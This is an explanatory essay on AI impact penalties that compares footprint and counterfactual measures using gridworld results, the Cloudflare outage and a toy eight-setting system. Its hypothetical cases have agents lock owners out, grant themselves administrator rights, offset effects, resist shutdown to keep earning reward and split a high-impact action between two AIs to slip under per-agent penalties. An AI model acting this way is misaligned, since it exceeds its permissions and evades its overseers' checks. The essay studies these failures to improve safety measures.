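# Why impact penalties based on the size of a change may miss small actions with large consequences

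## Impact penalties and the problem of the small action

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward by an amount that grows with the agent's measured effect on its environment. An agent here is any program that picks one action after another, such as one that steers a robot or edits files on a server. Designers use the penalty to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. Most proposals for impact penalties date from 2016 to 2020, when researchers tested them in small simulated worlds.

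Impact penalties have had trouble from the start with actions that change almost nothing at first and a great deal later, such as editing one startup setting on a computer or replacing one password. The penalty for such an action depends on what the designer counts as impact. The most obvious measure, the amount of change, results in a very small penalty.

### Why designers want to charge for change

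*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the field its standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the robot's path. Since the reward depends only on where the box ends up, a robot that has learned to maximize reward will probably knock the vase over, even if the path around it is barely longer.

Subtracting points for breaking the vase wouldn't stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or gouging the wall, and nobody can list every such mishap in advance. A reward that depends on one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else zero value, so the agent will cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

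One proposal is therefore to penalize change itself. The argument is that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so an unplanned change is more likely to hurt than to help. This seems right, and it supports a penalty on unplanned change in general, but it gives no reason to think that harm increases with the size of the change. That is a further assumption, and small actions with large consequences are counterexamples to it.

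The worry is older than modern machine learning. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. They proposed explicit rules to prevent this. A "dont-disturb" rule set a condition that the agent must not violate even under direct orders, for example that no file may be deleted unless a copy exists on tape. A "restore" rule required the agent to clean up afterwards, for example by recompressing files it had unpacked, unless the order required leaving the changes in place.

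An impact penalty is an attempt to avoid having to write such a list of rules. The Alignment Forum's *Low impact*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the idea, explains the hope behind this. A full account of which parts of the world matter would depend on human values, and it would be long and easy to get wrong. "Disturb as few things as possible" is short, and an agent could perhaps learn it from a manageable amount of training. If told to paint all cars pink, such an agent would paint the cars and leave the rest of the world alone.

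Developers of current systems also want to limit side effects, even where they don't use impact penalties. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains the company's written guidance for its models and says an agent is expected to fill in the details of a vague instruction by itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". This guidance includes no numerical penalty, but anyone checking whether an agent has followed it still needs some idea of which side effects are large.

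### The formula

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *state* describes the environment at one moment. At each time step, the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, after each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor*, a number below 1, once for every step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point of reward 69 steps away counts for about half a point now.

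The theory also needs an action that amounts to doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, so that the environment carries on without the agent's contribution.

Krakovna and colleagues also give the penalty its general form. In state $s_t$ the agent takes action $a_t$ and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. The agent then receives

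$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task. The state with the prime mark, $s'_{t+1}$, is the *baseline*, the state with which the penalty compares the actual one; it might be the state in which the agent started, or the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing. The *deviation measure* $d$ is the rule that turns the gap between the two states into a number. Researchers have filled it in with, among other things, the amount of change, the loss of states the agent could still have reached, and the change in how much reward the agent could still collect. The last part, $\beta$, is the strength of the penalty.

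Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette to explain why designers should not simply forbid side effects. An agent that may never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs, even if its owner wants an omelette. A penalty lets the agent cause a side effect when the reward is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent loses 1 point by walking round a vase and gains 20 by making an omelette, and that the deviation measure is 4 for a broken vase and 4 for broken eggs. With $\beta$ at 1, breaking the vase brings a penalty of 4 and saves only 1 point, so the agent walks round it. Breaking the eggs also brings a penalty of 4, but the omelette gains the agent 20 points, so it cooks. Any $\beta$ between 0.25 and 5 produces this sensible behaviour. Below 0.25 the agent breaks the vase, and above 5 it doesn't make the omelette.

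In practice the designer does not know where that range lies. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the common method of starting with a very strong penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful. If the designer lowers it in fixed steps and the useful range is narrow, one step may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

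A limitation of $\beta$ that matters more for small actions is that it multiplies every deviation by the same number, so changing it raises or lowers all the penalties together and never alters their order. If $d$ rates a harmless action above a disastrous one, any penalty strong enough to deter the disastrous action penalizes the harmless one even more. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example from chemistry. An AI system runs a plant and is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It can use a reaction that yields a little waste, mostly toxic, or one that yields more waste, all of it harmless, and it picks the toxic one. A weaker penalty doesn't change that choice, a stronger one eventually makes the system shut the plant, and no setting in between leads to the harmless reaction, because the penalty measures waste by its mass.

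The formula also depends on a predictive model, though no symbol in it stands for one. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, break the problem into three needs: a default world for comparison, a measure of impact, and a model that predicts what an action will do. Without the model, the agent cannot work out what the world would have looked like without its action, and it cannot penalize an action today for damage that will happen next week. Weld and Etzioni avoided this difficulty by assuming that the agent was the only cause of change, that every action had fully predictable effects, and that each action's description listed everything it would alter. Under those assumptions, the description of an edit that wipes a disk at the next restart would list the wiped disk, but real software rarely comes with such descriptions.

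### Footprint and leverage

The *footprint* of an action is how much of the described state of the world it changes, measured by counting the altered variables or by computing a distance between the states before and after. The footprint therefore depends on the description. Deleting a folder has a large footprint if the description lists each file on the computer separately, but none if it records only whether the computer is running.

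A *high-leverage action* is one that changes little state directly but causes large changes later or through others. The term comes from systems analysis, whose practitioners look for places where, as Meadows writes in *Leverage Points*, "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything".

Amodei and colleagues described a small action with large consequences in 2016, when they considered a penalty on *empowerment*, a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent's choices determine what happens next. Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. It has two options, to press or not to press, so its empowerment through the button is at most one bit. An agent whose every movement a bystander writes down in a notebook scores the maximum, because its choices fully determine what is written. The measure ranks these two agents in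 the wrong order because it counts distinguishable outcomes and ignores how much each one matters.

A Cloudflare outage is a well-documented example of a small change with large consequences, though it involved no AI agent. Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic stopped. According to the company's account, published the same day (Cloudflare, 2025), the trouble began at 11:05 UTC with a change to database permissions. Users of the database already had implicit access to certain underlying tables. The change made that access explicit, so a query about the database's structure would now list those tables too.

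One program used such a query to build a "feature file", a list of the traits a machine-learning model uses to tell automated visitors from human ones. Because the query did not specify a database, it returned duplicates after the change, and the file doubled in size. Cloudflare's systems rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network, where the software could handle at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The larger file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The outage, the company's worst since 2019, began at 11:20 according to the text of Cloudflare's account and at 11:28 according to its timeline. Core traffic was largely flowing again by 14:30, and the last systems recovered at 17:06.

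A measurement of the permissions change at 11:06 would have found every website still loading and the same data in the tables. It would also have found a few changed access rules, as the engineers intended. Nothing in those rules showed that they were dangerous, because the danger came from an unfiltered query in one program and a fixed limit in another. If the query had named its database, the same change would have done no harm. An action's leverage therefore depends on the systems around it as well as on the action itself, and measuring only the altered setting cannot detect it.

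The case also suggests how hard it would be for a prediction model to foresee such an outage. Cloudflare's engineers knew their own systems but did not foresee the chain of events, or recognise it at once when it happened. The database was only partly updated at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team initially suspected an attack. To penalise an agent for this outage at 11:05, an impact penalty would have needed a better forecast than the engineers had. Once they found the cause, it was easy to reverse: they restored an earlier version of the file and restarted the software.

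### Registry settings and credentials

Two kinds of small change recur in discussions of software agents, and both deserve a plain explanation.

The registry is the central database in which Windows and the programs on it keep their configuration, and a registry setting is one entry in it. Microsoft's *Windows registry information for advanced users* warns that an incorrect edit can cause problems serious enough to require reinstalling the operating system. Some entries take effect only when the computer next starts. Microsoft's *MoveFileExA function (winbase.h)* describes one that lists files for Windows to rename or delete at the next restart. Russinovich (2020) explains its everyday purpose. An update often has to replace a file that is in use, and it can do so only at a restart, before anything has opened the file again.

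A program that adds a file to this list immediately gets a success message, which means only that the entry is in the registry. The file stays in place until the restart and is deleted after the program has stopped running. Russinovich offers a small tool that prints the pending list, which an administrator could check, but most people would have no reason to look.

A credential, in everyday use, is whatever a person or program presents to a computer system to prove its identity, such as a password or a digital key. NIST, the US standards agency, uses narrower terms in its *Glossary* of digital identity, where a password is an "authenticator" and the credential is the record that ties it to somebody's identity. This section uses the everyday sense. A credential takes up a few bytes, so replacing one changes very little data, but it determines who can access everything the credential protects.

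### A system with eight settings

A made-up computer system, small enough to work through by hand, allows a fair comparison between ways of measuring impact. Its state consists of eight yes/no settings, which makes 256 combinations. One setting is a switch whose function varies from case to case. Three settings represent files, each either readable or permanently lost. The remaining four are scratch settings. The agent can flip them freely, and nothing depends on them. At the start, the switch is in its proper position and all three files are readable. The discount factor is 0.99.

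The agent has some ordinary job to do on this system. Four test actions, none of which the job calls for, serve as the trial cases:

| Action | What changes at once | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **A. Registry edit** | The switch, a startup setting, goes from good to bad. | The agent could still restore it. If the switch is still bad at the restart, *D* steps later, all three files are lost. |
| **B. Tidy-up** | All four scratch settings flip. | Nothing. |
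| **C. Lockout** | The switch is the owners' password. The agent replaces it and keeps the new one. | The owners can no longer get in. All three files survive. |
| **D. Self-granted access** | The switch is an administrator right. The agent takes it. | Nothing by itself. The agent could have taken the right at any other step just as easily. |

An italic *D* stands for the delay before the restart and is unrelated to action D. The clock that triggers the restart is not one of the eight settings. It runs whether or not the agent acts, and a restart does no harm if the switch is in its good position.

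Action A follows the pattern of the Windows entry that lists files for deletion, simplified so that a single setting marks all three files. Action B is the control. It changes four times as many settings at once as any of the others and has no consequences, so owners would not mind it. They would want A stopped before the restart, and they would surely object to C even with every file intact, because the agent now decides whether they can use their own system. D is harder to judge, because an unused right harms nobody, yet few administrators would be happy to find that a program had given itself one.

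The agent's model of this system is complete and correct, including the restart. Cloudflare's engineers didn't have such a model, and neither does any agent on a real network. But because the agent's forecasts here are perfect, a penalty that is too low for A or too high for B must result from how impact is measured.

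## The footprint view: impact is how much of the world changes

On the footprint view, an action's impact is how much of the world it changes, regardless of which things change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes penalties on irreversible or large-scale change as among the first approaches to side effects.

The main attraction of the footprint view is that the designer needs no theory of human values and no list of dangerous things to leave alone. Such a list becomes unreliable once the agent can affect something new, as the *Low impact* entry on the reference site Arbital points out. Most catastrophes also change a great many things. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI whose goal is making paperclips and that becomes powerful enough to take over the Earth's resources and start colonising other planets for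 more. Changes that large would show up in almost any description of the world.

Keeping the penalty separate from the task reward may also make an agent's goals easier to understand. Krakovna suggested this on AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI safety. However, she had in mind a penalty learned partly from human preferences, which would be less independent of values.

The penalty is also easy to compute if the designer can read the state before and after the action, but this can be hard to do. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that advanced agents work in environments that nobody can fully observe, so existing impact measures suit only simple settings such as gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of a few squares.

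### From counting variables to billions of questions

The Arbital entry describes the world as a set of variables. The goal, which it calls a minimum footprint, is for an agent to change as few of them as it can while doing its task. Counting changed variables fails when the description is detailed enough, because every movement shifts some atoms and so affects everything a little. The entry therefore considers measuring the distance between the expected outcome of the agent's plan and the outcome of doing nothing, in whatever units the agent's model of the world uses.

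Armstrong and Levinstein start from coarse measurements. They would describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on all of them count as the same world. Let $X$ be the event that someone switches the AI on, $\neg X$ the event that it stays off, and $V_w$ the list of values in world $w$. The penalty is then

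$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

or, in words, the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one list of values. Nobody has to measure the variables. The AI only has to estimate how its own existence affects them.

The hope is that no AI could gain great power without changing some of these facts. A change in the variables would then serve as a warning, which has to come early because an AI that already controlled the world could set each variable to any value.

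This measure compares forecasts rather than just counting what has changed so far. In the eight-setting system, suppose the forecasts concern a moment after the restart. If nothing is random, each of the four test actions is certain to produce a combination of settings that would not otherwise occur, so each gets the maximum penalty of 1. If instead the four scratch settings flip at random by themselves, all 16 of their combinations are equally likely whatever the agent does. The tidy-up then no longer affects any probability, so its penalty falls to 0, while the registry edit, the lockout and the self-granted access each get 1/16.

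This is an improvement because the harmless action now has the lowest penalty. But the registry edit, which destroys three files, gets the same penalty as an unused access right. Each additional random yes/no variable also halves the 1/16, so with a billion of them the penalty is practically zero for any action. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. One obvious candidate, half the sum of all the differences, brings the three penalties back up to 1.

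They also deliberately let through one kind of small action with large consequences. In their example, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on election day. Because of this, he votes for Alice, who wins narrowly. They don't want to call this high impact, since many trivial things could have swung such a close election and nobody could have predicted that this one would. The registry edit is different because anyone who knows about the restart can predict the loss of the files.

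Another of their proposals equates low impact with leaving few traces. If no record remains of somebody who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. The proposal measures impact by how much data about the future an ideal observer would have to sample to detect that the AI had ever been on. This measure can understate the impact of small actions. Suppose an observer knows the original state of the eight settings and inspects four at random. The observer detects the replaced password half the time but the tidy-up 69 times out of 70, so the measure rates the lockout as less impactful than the tidy-up.

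### Permitted changes and final states

A whitelist is a stricter form of the same idea. The designer lists the changes that the task may cause and penalises all others.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use this kind of test to grade current software agents, not to penalise them during training. They built working replicas of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and gave nine language models 224 tasks, such as deleting a misfiled document. Because the replicas are databases, the test can copy every table before and after the task and list all the differences. Each difference must match a change that the task called for or be in a field that the designers chose to ignore, such as a timestamp. Any other addition, deletion or edit counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task. The best model passed 76 per cent of the tasks and the worst 29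 per cent, but some of the failures were tasks that the models did not complete.

Such a test would catch all four test actions, since the job calls for none of them. A whitelist doesn't exempt small changes, so altering one password fails the task just as deleting a thousand files does. The tidy-up also fails, unless somebody has put the scratch settings on the list of things to ignore.

The list does not catch permitted changes that have harmful consequences. The change to database permissions that led to Cloudflare's outage would have passed, because it altered the access rules that the engineers meant to alter. Pysklo and colleagues also leave out notifications, analytics and caching, on the grounds that the agent cannot observe them and they don't matter for the evaluation. That is sensible for a benchmark, but in a working company a notification may prompt other people and programs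 to act.

Where a whitelist restricts which changes an agent may make, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, restrict how far the world may end up from where it was. They add a penalty based on a distance between states and prove that its total size depends only on the agent's final impact. A simple scheme with this property makes the agent pay at each step for any increase in the distance $D$ since the step before, and refunds any decrease. Over $n$ steps everything in between cancels:

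$$[D(s_1) - D(s_0)] + [D(s_2) - D(s_1)] + \dots + [D(s_n) - D(s_{n-1})] = D(s_n) - D(s_0)$$

An agent that has to move a chair to get past it can avoid a penalty by putting the chair back. Griffin and colleagues found that their penalties prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds and still let the agent finish its task.

A penalty on final impact can miss the consequences of a small action if they occur after the agent's assignment ends. If the assignment finishes before the restart, the final state contains one bad startup setting and three undamaged files. The penalty also ignores harm that the agent reverses before the end. An agent could lock the owners out for the whole assignment, restore their password at the last step and incur no penalty.

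### Scoring the four actions

The simplest version of the footprint view counts the settings that differ immediately after the action. The first column of numbers below shows that count, and the other columns show three attempts to fix it.

| Action | At once | After the restart | At once, ignoring scratch settings | After the restart, ignoring scratch settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Registry edit** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
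| **B. Tidy-up** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **C. Lockout** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **D. Self-granted access** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The immediate count ranks the harmless action worst. Suppose each of the four actions would earn the agent 2 points and the penalty strength is 1. The agent would reject the tidy-up, which would leave it 2 points worse off, but would lock out the owners for a net gain of 1 point.

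Part of the error comes from counting too early. The three files are still readable at the moment of the registry edit. Counting after the restart, or simulating the restart, raises the edit's score from 1 to 4. That only ties it with the tidy-up, and it doesn't raise the lockout's score, because the lockout never changes more than one setting, however long one waits.

The footprint view also errs by giving every setting the same weight. In Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant, a penalty on the mass of waste pushes the AI towards a small quantity of poison, because a kilogram of poison counts the same as a kilogram of oxygen. The error here doesn't depend on a delayed effect, since the poison is toxic from the start. Lindner and colleagues add that equal weights discourage good changes too. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would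 give it a reason not to do so.

Ignoring the scratch settings gives them a weight of zero, which puts the tidy-up at the bottom. Adding the later count puts the registry edit at the top. Both repairs work, but they require information that the simple count did not. The later count requires a forecast, and setting the weights requires knowing that nothing depends on the scratch settings. A designer could spare the agent the forecast by giving the startup switch a very large weight, but the designer would first have to work out what the switch does at the next restart.

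A variable can also be given a large weight for different reasons. Armstrong distinguishes two in *Low impact versus low side effects*, using the surface temperature of Venus as his example. If the weights express what people care about, Venus should get very little, since most people would accept a cure for cancer that warmed Venus by one degree. But weights meant to detect an AI that has grown too powerful should give Venus more than almost anything on Earth, because only an immensely powerful AI could affect it.

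A startup setting suits both purposes poorly. Its owners value it only for what it controls, and it would make a poor alarm because any ordinary program can alter it. Armstrong's most extreme example has the same structure. An AI trying to stay close to some ideal world might take control of every human brain. This would move a few variables away from their ideal values, perhaps those for the metal in people's heads, but the AI could then direct human behaviour so that all the other variables matched the ideal.

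### Coordinates for a laser

Armstrong's post *High impact from low impact* describes a thought experiment in which a small output can have a very large effect. An asteroid is heading for the Earth. A laser could destroy it, but the operators need coordinates to aim the laser, and they ask an AI with an impact penalty to supply them.

The AI's whole output is a pair of numbers. If the penalty counted only immediate changes, this would be about as small as an action gets, and the AI would answer. But Armstrong's AI forecasts the results of its answers, and it would refuse because saving the planet is an enormous change compared with letting the asteroid hit. The forecast correctly identifies a high-leverage action, but the refusal blocks an action that everybody wants.

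Armstrong gets around the refusal by using two AIs. The operators ask one for the horizontal coordinate and the other for the vertical coordinate, and have each assume that the other's message will arrive scrambled. Each AI concludes that the laser will miss whatever it answers, so a correct answer would have almost no impact. Both answer correctly, and the laser destroys the asteroid.

One reader of the post objected that each AI must give some probability to the other coordinate arriving by another route. Another pointed out that if the operators can make an AI act on a false belief, they don't need to split the coordinates, and if they can't, the AI will probably see through the arrangement. Armstrong and Levinstein, who repeat the example, accept a narrower limit, which is that the method breaks down for robots that can move around and notice that the other is switched on.

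Whether or not the trick would work on a clever AI, it exposes a gap in penalties that each agent calculates separately. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge, as a known problem with their approach, that several low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. That impact could be harmful. For example, two software agents could each supply half of a damaging startup edit, and if each assumed that the other half would never arrive, each would forecast no harm.

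### Is the state of the world the wrong thing to measure?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks the problem is more fundamental than timing or weights. His first post about impact proposed a whitelist, but in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* he rejected the assumption that impact is mainly about how the world's state changes.

Turner gave himself three minutes to think of counterexamples to one version of that assumption, which says that impact means objects turning into different kinds of object. They included losing one's keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical test at college and losing one's sight. The lost keys are intact and only a few metres from where they should be, but their owner cannot get into the house. Being locked in a room closely resembles the lockout in the eight-setting system, since one bolt moves and everything else stays as it was. Turner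 also imagines the opposite case, in which somebody jumbles stars that no one can ever reach, a huge change of state that would matter to nobody.

Turner accepts that something must differ physically before an event can matter to anyone, but he argues that a physical difference isn't enough. He thinks his mistake was to ask how different two states of the world are instead of why people regard some events as a big deal. His answer is that people care about changes in their ability to get what they want, and the attainable-utility view starts from this idea.

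Several readers defended measuring impact by changes in the state of the world. One argued that the jumbled stars are a huge change only to somebody with a complete description of the universe, which no agent has. In this reader's view, a useful agent works with a simplified model that leaves out the air it displaces as it moves. If people matter to the agent's plans, even as obstacles, the model will represent them in detail and so will already provide a sensible measure of impact.

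This reply works well for the stars example but less well for the keys example. An agent's model contains whatever helps the agent, which may not be what its owners care about. An agent with no use for the three files could leave them out of its model, and the registry edit would then count as one changed setting both before and after the restart.

Another reader observed that measures based on the state look easier to calculate than measures that require a detailed understanding of human values. This is plainly true of the immediate, unweighted count, but it becomes less true with each repair, and the lockout shows how much more repair is needed. Even the most heavily repaired count in the table gives the lockout and the self-granted access the same score, because each flips one switch.

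A defender of the footprint view could separate them by adding a ninth variable, "the owners can log in". After the restart, with the scratch settings ignored, the registry edit would score 4, the lockout 2, the self-granted access 1 and the tidy-up 0, which is probably the order most administrators would choose. But the new variable records something the owners can do, and a designer would add it only after asking what the owners want from their system.

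## The counterfactual view: impact is the difference from a world without the action

On the counterfactual view, an action's impact is the difference between the future that follows it and the future that would have followed without it. Counting changes immediately after the registry edit gives a score of 1, because the three files have not yet been lost. Their loss is as much a result of the edit as the changed switch is, so it counts toward the edit's impact. An action whose first change is small can have a large impact, because that change is only the earliest part of the difference.

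The comparison also avoids penalizing the agent for changes it did not cause. If an earthquake breaks a vase while a robot is moving boxes, a count of everything that has changed since the robot started includes the vase, but a comparison with a world without the robot does not, because the vase breaks there too.

The hard part is deciding what "without the action" means. Researchers have tried three answers, and each can give the agent a bad incentive.

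### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state that would exist by now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Its earlier actions still stand.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and pointed out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how people have arranged the world. The starting-state baseline assumes that the present state suits them. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way suit them, including those that will change the state. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep adjusting those processes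 in response to the agent.

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds to distinguish the three baselines. In the first, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. It should leave the dish alone. But eating the sushi can't be undone, so the starting-state baseline counts the customer's meal as a permanent change, which the agent can prevent by taking the dish off the belt. They call this *interference*.

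The researchers scored the results from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour. With the starting-state baseline, a penalty on lost reachable states and a penalty on changed attainable reward both scored 0. With either of the inaction baselines, both scored close to 1. They tried eight penalty strengths between 0.1 and 300 for each design and kept the best one, so a poor choice of strength is unlikely to explain the failures.

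*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined interference formally. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the side-effect term left, it can do better than by following the default course. In the eight-setting system, the agent has this incentive when the penalty counts changes from the starting state. If the owners are about to delete the three files themselves, the agent receives a penalty of 3 for letting them and a penalty of 1 for replacing their password to stop them, so it would lock them out even if it had no task to do.

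In the second gridworld, a vase on the belt breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would have broken. Under the inaction baseline, a rescued vase is therefore a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. If the deviation and penalty strength are both 1 and the rescue happens at step 5, the agent loses another 15 points by standing still with the vase safe. It can stop the losses by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. This is called *offsetting*, which means undoing the effects of one's own actions to return to the baseline.

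In the tests, the agent did this under several penalties that used the inaction baseline. It left the vase off the belt under penalties that applied only to irreversible losses, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and there was nothing to offset. Every penalty worked with the stepwise baseline, because the agent is penalized once for moving the vase, at the same step as it earns the reward, and is not penalized for staying put afterwards.

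The 2026 paper *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still defines the attainable-utility penalty by the distance from one fixed baseline action.

### Looking further than the next step

By itself, the stepwise baseline handles small actions with delayed effects very badly. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the moving belt. One step later the vase is whole, as it would have been had the agent done nothing. When the vase finally breaks, the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing at that last step, when the vase was already on the belt. The vase breaks in that world too, so the agent is penalized for moving the vase but not for breaking it.

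The registry edit works the same way. The penalty is 1 when the agent makes the edit. At the restart, the files would disappear even if the agent did nothing, so the penalty at that step is 0 and the total doesn't include the loss of the files.

The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing further. The agent's model runs two of them, one from the actual state $s_t$ and one from the baseline state $s'_t$. If $I^k(s)$ is the state that results from $k$ steps of doing nothing in state $s$, the penalty depends on the gaps

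$$d\big(I^k(s_t);\ I^k(s'_t)\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

At $k = 0$ this is the old comparison, in which both vases are whole. A few steps later, one of them is broken. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step, whereas Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight. Deciding how far ahead the simulation has to run is a separate and serious problem.

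In the eight-setting system, a rollout that continues past the restart raises the registry edit's score to 4, the same as the harmless tidy-up's, and leaves the lockout's at 1. Looking ahead includes delayed changes in the score but doesn't alter how much each change counts.

A defender of the view could fairly object that the eight-setting system has no working owners. Real owners would have edited their files that week, and a lockout would prevent those edits, so a comparison of futures would find many differences. But the number of differences then depends on how busy the owners are. If the agent locks them out over a quiet weekend, almost nothing differs, even when the one thing they needed to do was urgent.

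### The open door

Undoing one's own effects isn't always bad. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase indoors. Closing the door offsets the effect of opening it, and any owner would want the agent to do so.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door after opening it, even with rollouts. When the agent opens the door, the rollout simulates it standing still while the wind blows in and breaks the vase, so the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase immediately. That penalty stays the same if the agent later closes the door. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, because once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because it compares the outcome with a house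 where the door is shut and the vase is whole.

The numbers are worse for the registry edit. Suppose the agent's job requires the startup switch to be in its bad position for a few steps, as an installer's might. The agent can then restore the switch before the restart or leave it.

| What the agent does | Stepwise, next step only (total) | Stepwise with rollouts past the restart (total) | Inaction from the start (at each step after the restart) |
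|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the switch and leaves it | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Edits the switch, then restores it | 2 | 8 | 0 |

With rollouts, the stepwise count gives a penalty of 4 for the edit and another 4 for the repair, because the repair also changes four future settings. An agent under this penalty would let the files be lost. A measure that penalized only losses would remove the penalty for the repair, but would still give the agent no reason to carry it out.

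Krakovna described the dilemma in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted under the name Vika (2020). The stepwise baseline treats everything the agent has already done as settled. This prevents bad offsetting, but it also means the baseline cannot make the agent stop a delayed effect that it has set in motion. In one of the post's examples, the agent is driving a car and accelerates towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking would probably bring a penalty. Stuart Armstrong commented that the stepwise penalty is therefore inconsistent over time. The agent takes the collision into account before accelerating, but no longer does so a moment later.

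Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of the task's purpose. Saving the vase was the purpose of the belt task, while opening the door was only a way to get to the shop. No baseline contains that information, so Vika proposes putting it in the task reward. The designer would return to the inaction baseline, which permits all offsetting, and reward the agent for every step at which the task remains done. An agent that earns a point for each step with an intact vase has no reason to put it back on the belt. If such a reward is impractical, the designer could restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward.

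Lindner and colleagues object to the continuing reward for three reasons. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore damage that comes with the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns rewards along the way. And an agent that collects points for as long as the task stays done has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal diagram of the task instead. The agent would not be allowed to undo whatever follows from the goal, such as the intact vase, but could undo everything else. This would work when the task has a clear goal and somebody can draw the diagram, but they regard offsetting in general as unsolved.

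### When doing nothing means a crash

Every version of the inaction baseline needs an action that counts as doing nothing, and for some agents that action is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. Spilling coffee in the car adds little to the damage from a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for it, and worse effects could go unpenalized for the same reason. Lindner and colleagues note that starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

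Software agents can be in the same position. If a server would fail within minutes without the agent that manages it, nearly any damage the agent does to that server looks like it would have happened anyway.

Rollouts make this worse by assuming that the agent also does nothing after its action. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that may jump but cannot plan its landing. An agent that stops a database to upgrade it would never restart it in the rollout, so routine maintenance would look like a permanent outage. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating something closer to what the agent will really do, such as its current policy.

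In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 account, the baseline represents what happens by default, although these examples may seem to call for one that describes good behaviour. Its purpose is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. Specifying what *should* happen usually takes human input specific to each environment, which impact penalties are meant to avoid. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested a compromise in which a simpler agent is trained and its behaviour is used as the default. That might well stop the car from crashing in the baseline, but the agent would then go unpenalised for any damage that the simpler agent would also do.

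### Comparing harm in place of change

A separate line of research keeps the comparison with a default action and changes what it compares. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a definition common in philosophy, by which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In simplified notation, the expected harm of action $a$ is

$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big]$$

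where $U_a$ is how well off the user ends up after the action and $U_{\bar a}$ is how well off the same user would have been, in the same circumstances, after the default action $\bar a$. The agent then maximises the user's utility minus $\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is the degree of aversion to harm. Improvements carry no penalty.

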